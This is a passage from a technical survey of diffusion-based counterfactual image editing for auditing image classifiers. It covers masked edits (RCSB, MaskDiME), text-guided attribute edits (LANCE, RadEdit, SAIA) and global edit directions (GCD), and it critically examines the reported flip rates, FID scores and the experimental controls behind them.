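On CheXpert, the mask lowered the mean pixel difference by only about a sixth, from 0.108 to 0.090, and the FID from 68.0 to 61.4. Raising the threshold from 0.15 to 0.3 brought the difference down to 0.036, so the size of the edited area depends heavily on the threshold. Weng and colleagues also tried a two-pass method, which completes an unmasked run, computes a single mask from it, and repeats the run with that mask. For ruler marks, this raised the average shift in the classifier's probability from 0.37 to 0.44, closing almost half of the gap to DiME. The two-pass method took 78 minutes for 1,000 faces instead of 46.

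ACE and FastDiME both select pixels by how much they changed, not by how much they influenced the classifier. As a result, the mask can keep an incidental shift in the hair and undo a faint change that affected the prediction.

### A region chosen before the edit

RCSB, a method by Sobieski and colleagues, takes a region $R$ and a target class, and treats the edit as inpainting. The image must keep its original pixels outside $R$, and the new content inside must look natural and lead the classifier to predict the target class.

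The generator is a Schrödinger bridge. An ordinary diffusion model learns a path from pure noise to images, whereas a bridge learns a path between two collections of images. Here one end consists of photographs with a hole full of noise, and the other of the same photographs intact. In the version that RCSB uses, the path between them is a straight line:

$$x_t=(1-t)\,x+t\,\big[(1-R)\odot x+R\odot\epsilon\big].$$

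Outside the region, both terms contain the same original pixel, so nothing changes there at any $t$. Inside the region, the image is a mixture of photograph and noise, as in FiRe. The classifier's input is therefore a noisy patch surrounded by the original branch and sky, whereas with ordinary diffusion the whole image would be noisy.

The noisy patch can still mislead the classifier, so RCSB computes the gradient at the denoised estimate. It averages the gradient over recent steps with Adam, a standard rule from network training, and divides it by the length of the first gradient. With $\bar g_n$ as the averaged gradient at step $n$ and $N$ as the first step, the update is

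$$x_{n-1}=\mu_{n-1}\,\hat x_0+(1-\mu_{n-1})\left(x_n+s\,\frac{\bar g_n}{\|\bar g_N\|_2}\right).$$

The weight $\mu$ grows as the image becomes cleaner and reaches 1 at the last step, so the classifier's influence fades out. Sobieski and colleagues chose this form partly to avoid adversarial changes at the end. RCSB has no distance term, so apart from the region, only the starting point keeps the edit close to the original. At $t=0.6$, the setting in the main experiments, the region still contains 40 per cent of the photograph. The printed algorithm does not copy the original pixels back outside the region, so an auditor should add that step or check that those pixels are unchanged.

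They also trained the bridge only on ImageNet, the classifier's training set, because a generator trained on billions of other images might add features absent from the classifier's training data.

The region can come from three sources. In the automatic version, a heat-map method called Integrated Gradients scores each pixel by its contribution to the prediction. The highest-scoring pixels are usually scattered, so RCSB adds up the scores within small square cells and keeps the top cells until they cover a chosen share of the image. For a photograph of a squirrel, cells of 16 × 16 pixels and a share of 5% selected the head. Alternatively, a segmentation model can outline an object named in a text prompt, such as "zebra", or the user can paint the region with a brush.

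Sobieski and colleagues tested RCSB by auditing a ResNet-50 on about 2,000 ImageNet photographs for each of three pairs of classes. The table gives the flip rate, with the FID in parentheses.

| Method and region | Zebra–sorrel | Cheetah–cougar | Egyptian–Persian cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVCE, whole image | 57.8% (33.1) | 99.0% (46.9) | 98.5% (46.6) |
| RCSB, highest-scoring 10% | 94.7% (8.0) | 100.0% (17.2) | 100.0% (23.0) |
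| RCSB, highest-scoring 20% | 97.4% (9.5) | 99.9% (23.4) | 100.0% (31.3) |
| RCSB, highest-scoring 30% | 99.7% (13.0) | 100.0% (30.2) | 100.0% (41.1) |
| RCSB, outline of the animal | 98.9% (32.8) | 99.4% (37.2) | 99.2% (52.0) |
| RCSB, random shapes, 10–20% | 87.6% (6.7) | 96.6% (9.0) | 96.9% (12.4) |
| RCSB, random shapes, 20–30% | 92.2% (7.8) | 99.6% (11.6) | 99.3% (17.7) |

With the smallest region, RCSB's FID is between a quarter and a half of DVCE's. Much of this difference comes from leaving 90% of the pixels alone, since RCSB's FID rises with the area edited and, for the cats, nearly reaches DVCE's at 30%. The paper also lists FIDs of 67.7 to 121.7 for ACE and LDCE, taken from earlier work. ACE's FID of 84.5 on zebras and horses is hard to believe as a measure of realism, because the same edits were more similar to the originals than RCSB's edits were. Part of the gap between ACE's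 and RCSB's FIDs may come from using different sets of photographs. The comparison with DVCE is safer because Sobieski and colleagues ran DVCE themselves.

In another experiment, the team kept the regions and the classifier's guidance but replaced the bridge with DDRM, which uses an ordinary diffusion model to fill holes. This version flipped at least 99.6% of predictions on every pair, with FIDs of 42.5, 60.5 and 59.2. The bridge thus makes the filling more realistic but isn't needed for the flips.

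The random shapes in the last two rows matter most for an audit. Sobieski and colleagues used them to imitate regions that a user might draw, and they count the high flip rates in RCSB's favour. But random patches covering 10 to 20% of the photograph flipped 88 to 97% of predictions, so a flip inside a region is weak evidence that the classifier relied on that region. Editing the highest-scoring 20% instead, with otherwise identical settings, raised the flip rate by only 3 to 10 percentage points. Many of the random patches must have covered part of the animal, so they are not a perfect control. Still, an auditor who paints over a suspected shortcut and gets a flip should try patches of the same size elsewhere before drawing a conclusion.

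When the edit is confined to a fixed region, all other pixels stay the same, so the change inside the region caused the flip, at least in that photograph. Sobieski and colleagues say one can state "with certainty" that the new prediction rests on the bird's modified feathers or on its modified head. This is true of the region, but the edit doesn't show whether the colour, the outline or some invisible pattern within it made the difference. Several regions may also each be enough to change the prediction. In one photograph of a cat, giving either the paws or the snout a tiger's colouring changed the prediction to tiger. Neither edit shows why the classifier had originally predicted a cat.

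The automatic region also depends on the heat-map method. Across eleven methods on the zebra task, flip rates ranged from 86.0% to 98.4% and FIDs from 7.5 to 15.2. Sobieski and colleagues chose Integrated Gradients because it gave the most balanced scores. These scores measure the quality of the edits, not whether the map highlighted the right cue.

### A region that follows the gradient

*MaskDiME*, from February 2026, recomputes the region at every denoising step. It combines DiME's loss with the one-step estimate that FastDiME uses, and adds two masks. At each step, it

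1. computes the gradient of the class loss at the current clean image and averages its size over the colour channels;
2. puts the pixels with the largest gradients into an outer mask, 5% of them for smiling and 10% for age and all other tasks;
3. puts the strongest half of these (a quarter on CelebA-HQ) into an inner mask, and widens both masks slightly;
4. takes a guided denoising step inside the outer mask and inserts the noised original everywhere else;
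5. builds the next clean image from the new denoised estimate inside the inner mask and the original photograph outside it.

In a CelebA face, the outer mask for a smile starts with about 820 pixels and the inner one with about 410. The inner mask is needed because the class gradient shrinks as the edit succeeds, so the terms that keep the image close to the original outweigh it and limit the edit. If the classifier receives only part of the edit, its gradient stays large for longer. Compared with using one mask for both purposes, the smaller inner mask raised COUT from 0.81 to 0.87 and left the FID at 0.71 and the flip rate at 100%. COUT ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how quickly the prediction moves to the target class as edited pixels replace the original ones, starting with those that changed most.

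In a timing test with 1,000 CelebA smiles, *MaskDiME* was more than 30 times as fast as DiME and 2.5 times as fast as FastDiME. It needed about a tenth of the memory of ACE or RCSB. Part of the speedup comes from multiplying the whole guidance term by a factor (eight on CelebA), so that fewer edits fail and have to restart with a larger class weight.

The next table compares image quality, again as flip rate with FID in parentheses. RCSB's ImageNet figures are those for the 10% region.

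| Task | FastDiME | RCSB | *MaskDiME* |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smiling | 99.0% (4.18) | 99.8% (2.98) | 100.0% (0.71) |
| CelebA, age | 98.6% (4.82) | 99.3% (2.94) | 100.0% (0.77) |
| ImageNet, zebra–sorrel | 14.0% (96.5) | 94.7% (8.0) | 99.7% (32.5) |
| ImageNet, cheetah–cougar | 18.0% (133.0) | 100.0% (17.2) | 100.0% (37.4) |
| ImageNet, Egyptian–Persian cat | 20.0% (193.6) | 100.0% (23.0) | 100.0% (36.2) |

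On faces, *MaskDiME* has the best scores, but its lead is smaller when the FID compares edits with photographs of other people instead of with their own originals. By that measure, it scores 3.29 for smiling and RCSB scores 4.79. On street scenes, ACE had a better FID than *MaskDiME* (1.02 against 3.19) and almost the same flip rate. On ImageNet, RCSB's edits look clearly more realistic. According to the *MaskDiME* paper, gradients can be noisy when there are many classes and may put the mask in the wrong place. Integrated Gradients combines gradients from dozens of intermediate images, which takes more computation than a single gradient but should give a steadier region.

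In an experiment on CelebA smiles, the stronger guidance without a mask gave an FID of 15.94. A fixed mask lowered the FID to 4.21 and an adaptive mask to 0.71. All three variants flipped at least 99.7% of predictions. With neither the stronger guidance nor a mask, only 55.2% flipped and the FID was 95.8. The paper attributes this poor result to the one-step estimate. That can't be the whole explanation, because FastDiME uses the same estimate and still flipped 99.8% of predictions without its mask in Weng and colleagues' test.

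### Fixed or adaptive regions

*MaskDiME* argues against fixed regions because the relevant area can shift as the image changes, as when a smile spreads from the mouth to the cheeks. In its example, the fixed mask produced an odd distortion near the corner of the mouth. FiRe compromises by letting the region grow but not shrink.

These arguments are about image quality, but an auditor has different priorities. With a fixed region, the auditor can state the claim in advance ("changing only the device flips the prediction") and test it on many images. But the real cue may lie outside that region. When ACE turned zebras into sorrel horses, some edits added a stable-like background as well as a brown coat. An edit restricted to the animal can't reveal a background cue. It will probably still flip the prediction, since RCSB rarely fails, so the auditor will have no sign that the region was wrong.

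An adaptive region doesn't require the auditor to suspect a feature in advance, but it depends on the gradients of the classifier being audited. A gradient measures the effect of a slight change to each pixel, so it may be small at a pacemaker even if removing the whole device would change the prediction a great deal. The mask would then leave the pacemaker out. MaskDiME's edits and the classifier's heat map both come from gradients of the same classifier, so their agreement, which the *MaskDiME* paper presents as a strength, is not independent confirmation. RCSB's automatic regions stay fixed during the edit, but they also come from the classifier's gradients, so they aren't independent either. Only a region from a segmentation model or a person is independent of the classifier.

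An auditor can first use edits with adaptive regions, or with no region limit, to look for a possible cue. The auditor can then outline that cue by hand in new images, edit only the outlined area, and compare the results with those of edits to other areas of the same size.

### Shortcuts that fit inside a mask

Pacemakers and ruler marks suit this approach well because they are compact, have clear edges, and could be absent without changing how the rest of the image looks. A mask can also keep the heart from changing along with the pacemaker, as it did in the text-guided edits. If the editable region covers the device and its leads but not the outline of the heart, the heart can't shrink. However, the generator may still draw the device back in if it has learned that enlarged hearts and pacemakers go together.

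Edits for age are harder to confine to part of the image. Jeanneret and colleagues observed that their edits for age covered a wider part of the face than those for smiling. In an X-ray, a mask large enough to cover all the signs of age would also cover much of the anatomy that the auditor wants to keep unchanged.

Each type of mask fails differently on lighting and texture. Suppose an edit brightens a whole scan by 0.1. A mask based on differences then allows changes everywhere, because all pixels changed equally. If the same edit also removes a pacemaker and changes those pixels by 0.8, the threshold rises to 0.12, and the mask undoes the brightening everywhere except around the device. An auditor wants this result from an attribute edit that targets the pacemaker, but it can be misleading in a class-flipping edit, because the classifier may have responded to both changes and the final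 image shows only one.

An edit confined by a gradient mask to 5 or 10% of the pixels cannot brighten the whole scan. At best it produces a bright patch, or some other local change with the same effect on the classifier. Confining the edit to a region fixed in advance causes a similar problem, because brightening only that region creates a step at its border that no scanner would produce. To test for image-wide cues such as overall brightness, an auditor has to let the edit reach the whole image and compare the result with an unedited reconstruction.

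## Changing a named attribute with a text prompt

An auditor who suspects that a classifier relies on a particular cue, such as the background, can describe a change to that cue in words and have a text-guided generator make it. This reverses the procedure of a class-flipping edit, because the auditor chooses the change first and then observes the classifier's response. The generator makes the change without access to the classifier. If the change is irrelevant to the class, a reliable classifier should give the same answer as before.

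This procedure does not steer the image towards a wrong classification, so it is unlikely to produce an adversarial perturbation. Auditors can also use the same edited images to test any number of classifiers, including ones they can only query. However, it is difficult to make the generator change only the attribute named in the prompt.

### One photograph through LANCE

Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, automated the whole test, including the choice of what to change. A photograph from the ImageNet class "hockey puck" goes through these steps:

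1. BLIP-2, a captioning model, describes it as "a hockey puck sitting on top of a wooden table".
2. A language model rewrites the caption, changing one aspect at a time. The table may become marble, or the scene may take place during a thunderstorm.
3. A text filter discards rewrites that alter the class itself. The language model also suggested replacing the puck with a basketball, which would make the label wrong.
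4. Stable Diffusion inverts the photograph, with null-text optimisation to keep the reconstruction accurate, and denoises it again under the new caption.
5. Image filters reject edits that don't match the change in the caption.
6. The audited classifier predicts a class for the original and for the edited photograph.

Prabhu and colleagues tuned the language model, LLaMA-7B, on only about 600 captions rewritten by GPT-3.5. It can change a caption's subject, its object, an adjective, the background (including the weather), or the domain, such as from a photo to a painting. The researchers checked 500 rewrites by hand and found that 89% made the requested type of change. In most of the failures, the model misidentified the object or the adjective.

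The main image filter uses CLIP, a pair of networks that map images and texts to vectors in a shared space. It compares the direction in which the image moved with the direction in which the caption moved:

$$\frac{\big(E_I(x')-E_I(x)\big)\cdot\big(E_T(c')-E_T(c)\big)}{\|E_I(x')-E_I(x)\|\;\|E_T(c')-E_T(c)\|}.$$

Here $E_I$ and $E_T$ are the image and text networks, $x$ and $c$ are the original image and caption, and $x'$ and $c'$ are the edited ones. The paper gives the score as 1 minus this cosine but keeps images that score above a threshold of 0.2, which would favour edits where the change in the image doesn't match the change in the caption. Presumably the filter uses the cosine itself. The edited image must also be closer to the new caption than to the old one.

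### How attention control keeps the layout

Changing one word in a prompt can produce a completely different picture, even from the same starting noise. LANCE prevents this with prompt-to-prompt editing, which reuses part of what the generator computed for the original caption.

A text-to-image model uses the prompt through cross-attention layers. Each location in the image has a query vector, and each word has a key vector and a value vector. The layer computes

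$$M=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right),\qquad \text{output}=MV,$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack the queries, keys and values, and $d$ is the length of a key. The entry $M_{ij}$ is the weight of word $j$ at location $i$, so each column of $M$ is a rough map of where that word applies.

Prompt-to-prompt editing takes the attention maps $M$ from a run with the original caption and the values $V$ from the new caption. Suppose a spot on the tabletop gives "wooden" a weight of 0.9 and "puck" a weight of 0.1. After the edit, "marble" gets the 0.9, so marble appears where the wood was. If the layer recalculated the weights, the new table might have a different shape or stand somewhere else. LANCE copies these maps for 80% of its 50 denoising steps.

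The generator also has self-attention layers, which relate locations in the image to one another and carry much of the information about outlines. Copying their maps preserves shapes more strictly but can prevent large changes, such as a new background. LANCE therefore tries copying them for between 40% and 90% of the steps and uses the CLIP score to choose among the results. Background edits need the most freedom, so they do the least to preserve the rest of the image.

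Attention control preserves the layout of an image but not the appearance of the things in it. In one LANCE edit of an image from the class "miniskirt", changing "woman" to "middle-aged woman" also altered the woman's clothes. Prabhu and colleagues point out that such an image isn't strictly a counterfactual, because more than one attribute has changed.

### Accuracy after the edits

Prabhu and colleagues tested LANCE on 15 ImageNet classes for which classifiers are known to rely heavily on context. Their edits of 750 validation photographs produced 781 images that passed the filters. They compared accuracy on the originals, unedited reconstructions, the LANCE edits, and edits from a simpler version that replaces a random word in the caption. The table gives the share of images for which the classifier's top prediction was correct.

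| Classifier | Original | Reconstruction only | Random word replaced | LANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 78.8% | 74.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 81.9% | 79.0% |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4% | 85.2% | 85.8% | 81.2% |
| CLIP | 56.3% | 55.9% | 50.1% | 48.3% |

LANCE lowers accuracy by 4 to 8 percentage points, while reconstruction alone has almost no effect. CLIP's larger drop is hard to interpret because CLIP also filters the edits. The filter keeps images to which CLIP responds strongly, so it may make CLIP look more sensitive than the other classifiers.

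The comparison also isn't matched image by image. Some photographs yielded several usable edits and others none, so the share of each class changed. "Swimming cap", for instance, produced many edits, and they were among the hardest for all the classifiers. Comparing each edit with its own original would remove this problem.

Prabhu and colleagues also measure the absolute change in the probability of the true class, $|p(y\mid x)-p(y\mid x')|$, which captures shifts in confidence even when the predicted class stays the same. By this measure, background changes had the largest effect, followed by domain changes, and ResNet-50 was the most sensitive classifier.

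To find patterns within a class, they grouped similar word changes and looked for the groups with the largest average effect. ResNet-50's confidence in "howler monkey" depended strongly on the colour of the background, and its confidence in "seat belt" on the type of vehicle, although the change of vehicle was barely visible. Its confidence in "dog sled" depended on the breed of dog, and dropped even when the new dogs were other popular sled breeds. The language model's suggestions are useful here because an auditor might not have thought of testing breeds. But it can only suggest changes that can be described in a caption, which rules out many textures and scanner artefacts.

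Fifteen people rated a sample of 50 edits, ten of each type. On a scale from 1 to 5, the images averaged 4.2 for realism, 4.5 for changing only what was necessary, and 3.7 for carrying out the requested edit. Background edits scored lowest on the last criterion, averaging 3.3, partly because some altered the wrong region. These ratings cover only edits that had passed the filters.

### Which failures count against the classifier

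The raters found the original label still plausible for 95% of the edits. The remaining 5% matters because the accuracy drops are also small. If 5% of the images no longer show their class, and ResNet-50 would otherwise have recognised 80% of these, wrong labels could account for about 4 points of its 5.8-point drop in accuracy. Fifty images are too few to estimate the share precisely, and a classifier may still predict the original class after an edit has removed it. Still, Prabhu and colleagues' view that such failures are too rare to be much of a problem seems too optimistic.

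Suppose an auditor starts with 200 correctly classified images. The classifier gets 8 wrong (4%) after reconstruction alone and 30 wrong (15%) after a background edit, so the edit adds 22 errors, or 11 percentage points. This supports the claim that changing the background, along with anything else the edit changed, caused more failures than reconstruction alone.

The difference of 22 failures is a net count, so it doesn't identify 22 particular images. If 6 of the 8 images that fail after reconstruction also fail after the edit, then 24 fail only after the edit and 2 fail only after reconstruction. With these numbers, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 6 to 16 percentage points. An edit also disturbs an image more than a reconstruction does, whatever the edit changes. To allow for this, the auditor could add a second control that replaces the background with another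 typical of the class.

The 24 images that fail only after the edit need a label check first, because the auditor would otherwise blame those failures on the background. One LANCE edit for the class "space bar" turned the typewriter into a stapler, which removed the space bar, so the classifier should change its answer. Edits to the subject or object of a caption are especially risky, as they made up most of the class-changing rewrites that got past LANCE's text filter. Background edits can keep the label correct but make the object harder to see. In another LANCE example, ResNet-50 no longer recognised a dog sled once the weather became misty. The mist may have obscured the sled, so the failure needn't mean that the classifier relies on clear weather.

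Checking only the failures would bias the result in the classifier's favour. Suppose 10 of the 200 edited images no longer show their labelled class, and the classifier changed its answer on 7 of them. The other 3 count as correct, although a classifier that still predicts "space bar" when the picture has none is probably relying on context. If all 10 had passed the reconstruction test, removing them from both comparisons leaves 23 failures out of 190 after the edit and 8 out of 190 after reconstruction. The difference falls from 11 to 7.9 percentage points. The 3 images are worth reporting separately. The person checking the labels should not see the classifier's predictions.

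### Two masks for a chest X-ray

In medical images, the generator often changes the cue being tested along with the named attribute. For *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) wanted X-rays that show a chest drain but no collapsed lung. Such images can show whether a classifier detects the disease or its treatment, but they are rare, making up only 1% of CANDID-PTX, the dataset the team used. When the researchers removed a collapsed lung using a text prompt and no mask, as LANCE does, the drain disappeared too.

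A single mask doesn't reliably solve this. DiffEdit, an earlier method, derives its mask automatically from the text. In Pérez-García and colleagues' tests, that mask often included the drain and missed parts of the collapsed lung, and its overlap with the correct region had a Dice score of only 18 out of 100. A hand-drawn mask of the collapsed lung is more accurate, but it may well contain part of the drain, because doctors insert the drain into the same space where the air collects. The generator can then erase the drain along with the collapsed lung. Keeping everything outside the mask frozen can also create visible seams at its border.

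RadEdit therefore uses an edit mask for what must change and a keep mask for what must stay. Everything outside both masks may adjust slightly. At each denoising step, the text guides only the area inside the edit mask:

$$\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t)+w\,m_{\text{edit}}\odot\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t)\big),\qquad w=15.$$

After the step, RadEdit restores the area inside the keep mask from the original image, noised to the same level, much as FastDiME does outside its edit mask. Where the masks overlap, the keep mask takes precedence because RadEdit applies it last. To remove a collapsed lung, the edit mask covers the collapsed area, the keep mask covers the drain, and the prompt is "No acute cardiopulmonary process", radiologists' usual phrase for a normal X-ray. The strong guidance removes the disease completely without affecting distant parts of the scan. Because RadEdit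 works on latents, the drain is preserved except for the autoencoder's compression errors.

The team trained the diffusion model on 487,680 chest X-rays from three collections, paired with report summaries or lists of findings. They then used a score like LANCE's to decide which edits to discard, but calculated it with networks trained on X-rays and radiology reports instead of with CLIP.

The masks also help preserve anatomy. In one experiment, the researchers added fluid to images of healthy lungs and checked whether a segmentation network still found the original lung outlines. Its Dice score was 95.5 on the unedited images, 93.9 after RadEdit, and only about 80 after LANCE-style edits. Replacing RadEdit's usual inversion, which records separate noise for every step, with DDIM inversion lowered the score to 86.2.

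### Stress tests on biased classifiers

Pérez-García and colleagues built two classifiers with a known bias. For the first, all X-rays with COVID-19 came from one source and all those without it from another, so the classifier could learn to recognise the source from the field of view or the letters that mark left and right. For the second, nearly all training images with a chest drain also showed a collapsed lung. The researchers then removed the disease from the test images and kept the other features. For comparison, they tested a less biased classifier for each disease.

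| Classifier | Accuracy on real test images | Accuracy on edited images |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, separate sources | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19, same source | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Collapsed lung, trained on CANDID-PTX | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Collapsed lung, also trained to outline lung and drain | 93.7% | 81.7% |

In these tests the edit changes the correct answer, so an unchanged prediction is an error, whereas LANCE counts a changed prediction as an error. The biased COVID-19 classifier still predicted the disease in 94.5% of the 2,774 edited images. Traces of disease left behind by the edit would have the same effect, but the comparison classifiers mostly labelled the same images as free of the disease, so leftover disease is unlikely to explain the drop in accuracy.

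The two columns aren't directly comparable, though, because the real test sets contain images with and without the disease, while the edited sets contain only images without it. A classifier that predicted "healthy" for every edited image would score 100% on the edited set, so the 76.0% doesn't show that the editing left no artefacts. For the collapsed lung, Pérez-García and colleagues attribute the comparison classifier's remaining gap of 12 points to a mild reliance on drains, but imperfect edits could also contribute.

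The tests show that the biased classifiers don't need the signs of disease, but not which cue they use instead. An edited image keeps the drain along with anything else that distinguishes patients who have one, such as their position during the scan. To test the drain itself, an auditor would have to remove it and leave the lung collapsed, or add one to a healthy patient's scan, much as Weng and colleagues do with pacemakers, guided by an attribute classifier. This limitation matters even more for COVID-19 because the available annotations were boxes around the disease, so the team kept everything outside them, including every difference between the two sources.

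RadEdit also takes more preparation than LANCE because someone has to suspect the bias first and supply the masks. It assumes that the disease and the correlated feature mostly occupy different parts of the image. Where that holds, editing adds a lot of test data. The real test set had only 16 images with a drain and no collapsed lung, and editing produced more than 600.

### Editors that follow instructions

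LANCE needs a caption of the whole scene and a second caption that differs in one detail. An instruction-following editor instead takes the image and a command, such as "change the suit to red", so another program can easily plan an audit and revise the plan after each result.

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built such a program, SAIA, around the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SAIA proposes an attribute on which a model may rely, edits or generates images to test it, and uses the model's scores to revise its hypothesis and choose the next test. The image generator itself still has no access to the audited model. Once SAIA reaches a conclusion, it generates new images with and without the attribute. If the scores of the two groups don't differ enough, it starts another round, with a maximum of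 ten rounds.

To test SAIA, Li and colleagues built 130 models with a planted dependence. Each combines an object detector with a second network that checks for a condition. One bird detector, for example, gives a reduced score unless the bird is on a beach. A language model judged SAIA's descriptions of the stronger dependences against those of three simpler methods and preferred SAIA's about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. SAIA had more trouble with models that had two planted cues. It found both cues in four of five models that required both, but in only one of five where either cue was enough, probably because it stopped after finding the first. Real classifiers may often be of this second kind, since a shortcut and the true feature can each be enough for a prediction.

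SAIA also reported that CLIP relies on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. The final check for such claims compares separately generated images rather than edits of the same photograph. A generated teacher in a classroom may differ from one elsewhere in age, clothing or pose, so this check provides weaker evidence than a matched pair would.

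SAIA's main scores evaluate its conclusions, not how often an edit followed its instruction. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, September 2026) reports how often edits succeeded with a recent editor, Qwen-Image-3.0, though the researchers made the images to train models that answer questions about pictures. For each of 5,079 questions, a planning model wrote an instruction for one local change that would make a different answer correct. The researchers counted 4,396 edits, or 86.6%, as successful.

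Sun and colleagues' paper doesn't define success at this stage beyond calling it "image-edit validation". A second model then compared each edited image with its original, and 2,959 pairs passed, which is 67.3% of the edits counted as successful and 58.3% of all attempts. Sun and colleagues describe this as a check that the answer has changed and the rest of the scene has not. But the prompt they print covers only how faithfully the edit follows the instruction, and it includes neither the question nor the answers. The 58.3% figure therefore depends on one model's assessment of whether the edit looks right.

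An audit might do better or worse than this. The planner could choose whichever wrong answer was easiest to depict, but an auditor has to make the change that tests the suspected cue. These edits are also meant to change the correct answer, while a background edit in an audit must preserve it. Sun and colleagues' pipeline made its edits in about 17 hours for 643 yuan (roughly 0.15 yuan per successful edit), so an auditor can afford to discard many of them. But if the editor fails more often on some kinds of image, discarding the failed edits leaves the classifier under-tested on those kinds.

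## Finding changes that work across a whole dataset

A single edit describes the classifier's behaviour on one image. Suppose an auditor edits five randomly chosen faces until an age classifier predicts "old", and all five gain glasses. The lower 95% confidence bound for the share of such edits that add glasses is only 55%. The evidence is even weaker if the auditor picked the five because they looked striking. Each edit also took its own path through the noise, so the five aren't repetitions of one experiment, and a person has to decide whether a thin frame on one face and dark lenses on another count as the same change.

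A global direction applies the same shift in the generator's internal representation to every image. The auditor can find the shift on some images and test it on others. An edit that changes the classifier's prediction on one image by accident will probably not do so on a thousand others.

StylEx, an earlier method, found such directions by training a GAN together with the classifier. In 2024, Sobieski and Biecek found them in a diffusion autoencoder trained without the classifier, and they needed only one image to do it.

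### A direction learned from one image

Their method, Global Counterfactual Directions (GCD), shifts the semantic code, the short vector that determines most of the image's content, and keeps the noise code fixed. Its loss has the usual two parts, here with equal weight: the classifier's score $f$ (positive for the original class, negative after a flip) and the perceptual distance from the original. Computing the gradient of this loss directly would require access to the classifier's weights and backpropagation through 250 denoising passes. GCD uses a small stand-in network instead:

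1. Encode one source image into its semantic and noise codes.
2. Add random vectors from a ball of radius 4 to the semantic code, and decode each result into an image.
3. Record the classifier's score for each image and its perceptual distance from the source.
4. Train a proxy, a network with five layers, to predict these two numbers from the shifted code.
5. Compute the gradient of the proxy's loss at the source image's code. Moving against this gradient, which GCD scales to length 1, should lower the loss fastest. This is the g-direction.

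GCD needs only the classifier's score for each image, so it also works on classifiers that the auditor can reach only through an online service. To edit a new image, GCD encodes it, tries 128 evenly spaced step sizes from 0 to 3 along the direction, and keeps the result with the lowest loss.

Surprisingly, this works even though the proxy learns from much smaller shifts than the edits use. In a space of 512 dimensions, a random vector of length 4 typically moves the code by only about 0.18 along any given direction. The classifier's response must therefore stay fairly regular over a long distance. On faces, the probability of the original class did fall smoothly as the step size grew.

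The proxy needs few queries, since the loss of the edits levelled off at about 8,192 perturbed images and was already close to that level at 1,024. The step search needs more on a large dataset, because it takes 128 queries per edited image, or 128,000 for a thousand images. Each edit also takes 32,100 denoising passes (100 to encode the image and 250 to decode each of the 128 candidates), compared with 1,830 for one attempt with DiME. An auditor who only wants the smallest step that flips the prediction could repeatedly halve the interval and reach the same precision in seven tries, if the probability falls steadily as the step grows.

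### Results on faces and X-rays

Sobieski and Biecek computed one g-direction for each task. The closeness score is the cosine similarity between a network's encodings of the original and the edit, and it is 1 when the encodings are identical. The encodings come from a face-recognition network for faces and a general image network for X-rays, so the face scores can't be compared with the X-ray scores.

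| Images and predicted class | Flip rate | Closeness |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smiling | 97.2% | 0.88 |
| CelebA, age | 96.0% | 0.75 |
| CelebA-HQ, smiling | 97.5% | 0.88 |
| CelebA-HQ, age | 96.0% | 0.82 |
| CheXpert, lung opacity | 91.4% | 0.84 |
| CheXpert, fluid around the lungs | 91.1% | 0.79 |
| CheXpert, support devices | 89.4% | 0.82 |
| CheXpert, partly collapsed lung (atelectasis) | 78.3% | 0.88 |
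| CheXpert, lung lesion | 74.7% | 0.78 |

On faces, GCD's flip rates are close to those of methods that use the classifier's gradient. For age on CelebA-HQ, GCD also preserved identity slightly better than the version of ACE with absolute pixel differences (0.82 against 0.81). However, its edits changed an average of 4.5 facial attributes, compared with 1.5 for ACE and 2.1 for DiME. This difference matters more to an auditor because each additional change is another possible reason for the flip.

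The flip rate can also overstate how global a direction is, because each image gets its own step size. A stricter test would apply the same step size to every image.

Different source images gave different directions. For age on CelebA-HQ, Sobieski and Biecek computed g-directions from five faces and tested each on 128 images. The average flip rate was 96.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, but the directions altered the eyes, chin and skin in visibly different ways. Several directions can therefore flip nearly every image, and an auditor who computes only one may miss cues that the others would have changed.

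To get more variety from a single source image, GCD also uses the proxy's second derivatives. These form a matrix, the Hessian, that describes how the loss curves around the source image's code. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular to one another, and GCD takes those with the strongest curvature as h-directions. Moving along an h-direction may not lower the score, so each one needs testing. For smiles on CelebA-HQ, the best three flipped 91.4%, 78.1% and 72.7% of predictions. Twelve others together flipped 94.1% when GCD chose the best of them for each image. For a partly collapsed lung, one h-direction flipped 99.2%, compared with 78.3% for the g-direction, so the g-direction isn't always the most global.

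Sobieski and Biecek applied a diffusion autoencoder trained on CelebA faces to ImageNet photographs and flipped the classifier's prediction from banjo to acoustic guitar on 88% of banjo images, and from cowboy hat to sombrero on 90% of cowboy hat images. A model trained on faces has had little chance to learn what distinguishes a guitar from a banjo, so some of these flips may come from distortions that happen to affect the classifier, although the paper presents them as evidence that the method also works on unfamiliar images. Running the classifier on unedited reconstructions would help to check whether the autoencoder's distortions alone cause flips, but it wouldn't rule out an adversarial edit, since a direction shared across images can also change predictions without meaningfully changing the object.

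### When one direction mixes two attributes

A g-direction tends to mix attributes by design. Suppose a classifier's score for "old" rises by 2 for each unit of wrinkles and by 1 for each unit of greying hair. The steepest direction then adds wrinkles and grey hair in a ratio of 2 to 1. As with text prompts, the generator may also add features it has learned to associate with age, such as glasses.

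Testing a global edit direction on more images doesn't help rule out accidental side effects. When each image is edited separately, these side effects differ from image to image and tend to average out. A global direction can add the same glasses to a thousand faces, making a side effect that doesn't influence the classifier look like a consistent finding.

Perpendicular directions don't solve this either, although Sobieski and Biecek expect h-directions to affect different attributes because they are perpendicular in the semantic code. If one axis stands for wrinkles and the other for glasses, the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) are perpendicular, yet each changes both attributes.

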